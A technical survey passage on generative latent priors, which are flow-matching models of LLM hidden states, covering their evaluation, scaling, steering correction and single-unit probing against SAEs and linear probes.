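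The SAE did much worse than the GLP, even though it only had to reconstruct real hidden states. But it is far smaller, and it is trained to reconstruct states accurately from a few directions rather than to produce a realistic overall distribution. On Llama 8B the gap was smaller. The GLP scored 5.93 and the SAE 6.91, against a floor of 2.60.

A low Fréchet distance doesn't show that a GLP has learned circles or curves. In the earlier example of seven days on a circle, both coordinates have mean 0 and variance ½, and they are uncorrelated. A round cloud with the same mean and variances would have a Fréchet distance of 0 from the circle. This is somewhat worrying because *Towards Faster Language Model Inference Using Mixture-of-Experts Flow Matching* (2026) reports that ordinary flow matching struggled with token vectors that form isolated clusters. If the weekdays are seven separate states,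 as Gupta and colleagues argue, researchers could check whether a GLP's samples fill the gaps between them, a test that Luo and colleagues don't report.

They did test whether the subject can use a GLP's output. They mixed Llama 8B's hidden states half and half with noise, had the GLP remove the noise, and put the results back into the model. This raised the model's next-token loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 for the SAE's reconstructions. The test is easier than generating states from nothing, because the mixture still contains much of the original states.

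### The return from more compute

For the GLPs trained on Llama 1B, the training loss followed the formula

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

where C is the amount of computation, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of hidden states. The 0.52 is the estimated loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because an average velocity can't match every individual one. More compute reduces only the second term. To halve that term, C must grow by a factor k for which k^(−0.169) = ½, so k = 2^(1/0.169), or about 60.

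The largest GLP used about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives a second term of 0.24 in the formula. Halving this term to 0.12 would take 60 times as much computation, for example with eight times the parameters and 7.5 times the data. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one A100, a data-centre chip, so one 60 times as long would take about eleven months on the same chip.

The formula doesn't distinguish a larger reader from more data, since both increase C. A follow-up, *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (Hinjos and Urcelay, 2026), varied the two separately. It trained GLPs on two versions of ESM-2, a protein language model that processes chains of amino acids much as other models process text. The two versions have 8 million and 650 million parameters. The readers in the main tests had 80 million and 1.28 billion, about ten times and twice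 the size of their subjects.

On the smaller ESM-2, an 80-million-parameter GLP trained on 100 million hidden states had a Fréchet distance of 3.88. An 11-million-parameter GLP trained on 500 million states reached 3.54 with less computation. By this measure, the extra data helped more than the extra size, although the larger GLP had a slightly lower training loss (0.924 versus 0.946). Training the larger GLP on the larger data set gave the best distance, 2.58.

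Training loss again depended on total compute, but the exponent was 0.056 instead of 0.169, so extra compute reduced the loss much more slowly. Hinjos and Urcelay treat this exponent as descriptive because their runs covered little more than a tenfold range of compute.

### Moving a steered state back

When steering pushes a hidden state too far from where real ones lie, the model's text becomes repetitive or garbled. To correct this, Luo and colleagues mix the steered state with noise at t = 0.5 and have the GLP denoise it in 20 steps. The noise hides part of the displacement, and the GLP fills in what is missing using what it learned from real states. Starting from a higher t gives a stronger correction but preserves less of the original state.

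In the two-entry example, suppose steering moves a state to (3, 2), which is off the line. With the noise (0.4, −0.6), the mixture is (1.7, 0.7), and a perfect GLP would turn this into (2.4, 0). The second entry returns to 0 whatever the noise, but the first changes from 3 to an average of 2.1 over many noise vectors. The correction therefore also moves the state along the line towards the mean.

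Researchers often call this a projection back onto the manifold. In a similar linear setting, *Denoising as Projection* (2026) shows that denoising reaches the nearest point only as the noise approaches zero.

The 3.4-billion-parameter GLP improved the trade-off between fluency and the strength of the intended concept in three tests on Llama 8B, covering sentiment, 500 randomly chosen SAE directions, and three personas, including an evil one. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards positive sentiment as it completed "Also last year, the government announced plans". Without the GLP, the model wrote about building a new "1," followed by a long string of zeros, while with the GLP and stronger steering, it wrote about a 1,000 km railway line.

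To see whether larger GLPs correct steering better, Luo and colleagues tested sentiment steering on Llama 1B, using steering vectors at least as long as the average hidden state. GLPs trained with more compute gave better results, and the scores closely tracked the training loss.

Luo and colleagues compared the corrected states only with uncorrected ones, so it isn't clear that steering needs a trained reader. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) corrects the steering vector instead, using a single matrix calculation and no second network. The method keeps the directions along which the target concept varies and removes those it shares with other concepts. It beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of model and task, on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, but a GLP wasn't among the six. Wurgaft and colleagues avoid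 the problem by steering along a curve fitted to real states.

Correcting hidden states with the GLP also had a side effect in the protein experiments. Hinjos and Urcelay repeatedly replaced parts of a protein with the model's predictions, without steering. Proteins that began with low or high hydrophobicity (a tendency to repel water) moved towards the middle. When the GLP corrected the hidden states along the way, both groups became more hydrophobic. The correction alone raised hydrophobicity by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is consistent with a pull towards what the GLP has learned is typical.

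After the researchers accounted for this bias, the correction still made steering much more effective. It also made steered states nearly as typical as unsteered ones by the GLP's own loss, which fell from 1.74 to 0.94, compared with 0.87 for unsteered states. However, this second gain disappeared once the model had turned the states into amino acids. When the researchers ran ESM-2 on the finished proteins, the hidden states were no more typical than those from uncorrected steering. They attribute this to the procedure for generating proteins, which rewrote too much of each one.

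### Probes that use a single unit

A GLP can also be used to answer yes-or-no questions. Luo and colleagues gave it hidden states with a little noise added and recorded the activations of its internal units, which they call meta-neurons. They tested 113 tasks, such as recognising whether an athlete plays baseball. For each task, they shortlisted the 512 units whose average activation differed most between the two answers, trained a probe on each, and kept the one that did best on validation data. The table compares these single-unit probes with probes that use every unit at once. All scores are AUROCs on separate test data.

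| Source of the units | Llama 1B, one unit | Llama 1B, all units | Llama 8B, one unit | Llama 8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Subject's neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Subject's hidden state | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The one-unit results don't show that a GLP beats an ordinary linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of the whole hidden state. A unit of the hidden state is one of its 2,048 entries, which generally have no meaning of their own. For example, suppose a property holds for the states (3, −1) and (−1, 3) but not for (1, −3) and (−3, 1). Either entry alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. The sum of the entries is 2 when the property holds and −2 when it doesn't, so a linear probe on both has an AUROC of 1.

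The fair comparison with linear probing uses all of the GLP's units, and it shows no advantage for the GLP. A linear probe scores 0.92 on Llama 1B's hidden state and 0.92 on all of the GLP's units, while the GLP's best single unit scores 0.84. For these tasks, the 3.3-billion-parameter GLP therefore made no more information available to a linear probe than the hidden state already did. Using a single unit still requires labels, because researchers need them to find the right unit.

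The GLP also had 196,608 units to choose from, compared with 8,192 neurons in Llama 1B. Luo and colleagues doubt that this difference explains its lead, since their Llama 8B GLP has fewer units than the SAE and still beats it. One-unit scores also rose with more training data, which doesn't change the number of units. An untrained GLP of the same size would have been a useful control.

### Whether the subject had isolated the concept

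A high one-unit score shows that the reader isolates a concept in a single unit. In the four-state example, a GLP unit that computes max(0, h₁ + h₂) would isolate a property that the subject spreads over two entries. If the subject still represents that property as a single direction, (1, 1), the reader has only changed the coordinates. But a GLP has several non-linear layers, so one of its units could also combine two facts that the subject never combined, as any powerful probe could.

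A GLP has two advantages over the other large readers here. It trains without labels, so it can't fit itself to the probing tasks. It also trains only on the subject's hidden states, not on text, so unlike a verbalizer it can't add facts about the world that it learned elsewhere. But it trains on a billion of these states, so when it reads one, it could apply patterns it learned from the others.

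Hinjos and Urcelay tested whether their GLPs' units contained information that SAE features did not. On 110 kinds of annotation for parts of proteins, the best single GLP units had an average AUROC of 0.90 for the smaller ESM-2 and 0.93 for the larger, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for SAE features. They then tried to predict each of these units' activations as a weighted sum of all 10,240 SAE features. The median R² was 0.76 for the smaller model and 0.73 for the larger, so the SAE features explained most of the variation in a typical unit's activation.

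For the concepts where the GLP had done better, Hinjos and Urcelay also trained probes on up to 20 SAE features together. These probes matched the single GLP unit on 94 of 104 concepts for the smaller model and on 101 of 105 for the larger. They conclude that a GLP mostly concentrates information that an SAE spreads over several features. But for the larger model, the GLP's units did no better than SAE features on ten numerical properties of whole proteins, such as molecular weight.

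These results compare two readers, so they don't show how the subject organises a concept. To show that, researchers would have to find the direction in the hidden state that a GLP unit responds to, change the state along that direction, and check whether the subject's behaviour changes as expected for that concept.

### What a learned density leaves out

Researchers have to name a GLP's units themselves by looking at the texts that activate them most, as they do for neurons and SAE features. The top texts for the baseball unit are plainly about baseball. On the project page for *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, the top texts for a unit that detects whether one sentence follows from another are about a bean diet, soil stabilisation and a Ninja Turtles fan site, so it would be hard to guess the unit's meaning from them.

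One way to add names is to train the generative model on descriptions as well. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used flow matching on the hidden states of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, together with descriptions such as "Be helpful", which a 0.6-billion-parameter model encodes. To classify a hidden state, the model runs the learned flow partway back towards noise and then forward again, once under each candidate description, and picks the description that rebuilds the state with the smallest error. On toxic text this gave AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.92, though the paper doesn't compare it with an ordinary trained probe. The names still come from people, because the training examples had labels.

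The density also doesn't capture how the subject uses its hidden states. If two networks produced the same states at one layer but processed them differently afterwards, their GLPs would be identical. For the toy network that adds three digits, a GLP could learn the plane that contains all the states, but not that only the middle entry affects the output.

Finally, a GLP models each token's hidden state separately. Shuffling the billion training states across positions and documents wouldn't change the distribution it learns. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the resulting limitation, that a GLP can't represent how the state at one word depends on the state at another. They also trained a version on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, which receives the layer number with each state, but it too treats the states as separate examples. On the middle layer, its Fréchet distance was 0.66, compared with 0.55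 for a GLP trained on that layer alone.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) trains readers to predict the average hidden state of an answer from the hidden states of the prompt, before the subject has written any of the answer. The subject was Qwen3.5 9B, and the flow-matching reader had only 353 million parameters. With few training prompts, a linear map best predicted the average over several sampled answers, but the non-linear readers overtook it as the number of prompts grew to 500,000.

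Flow matching can also predict how much a model's answers to the same prompt will vary. On prompts like those in training, it did slightly worse than a simpler reader that predicts a normal distribution, but it did slightly better on two unfamiliar sets of prompts. Both overestimated the variation by 30% to 96%.
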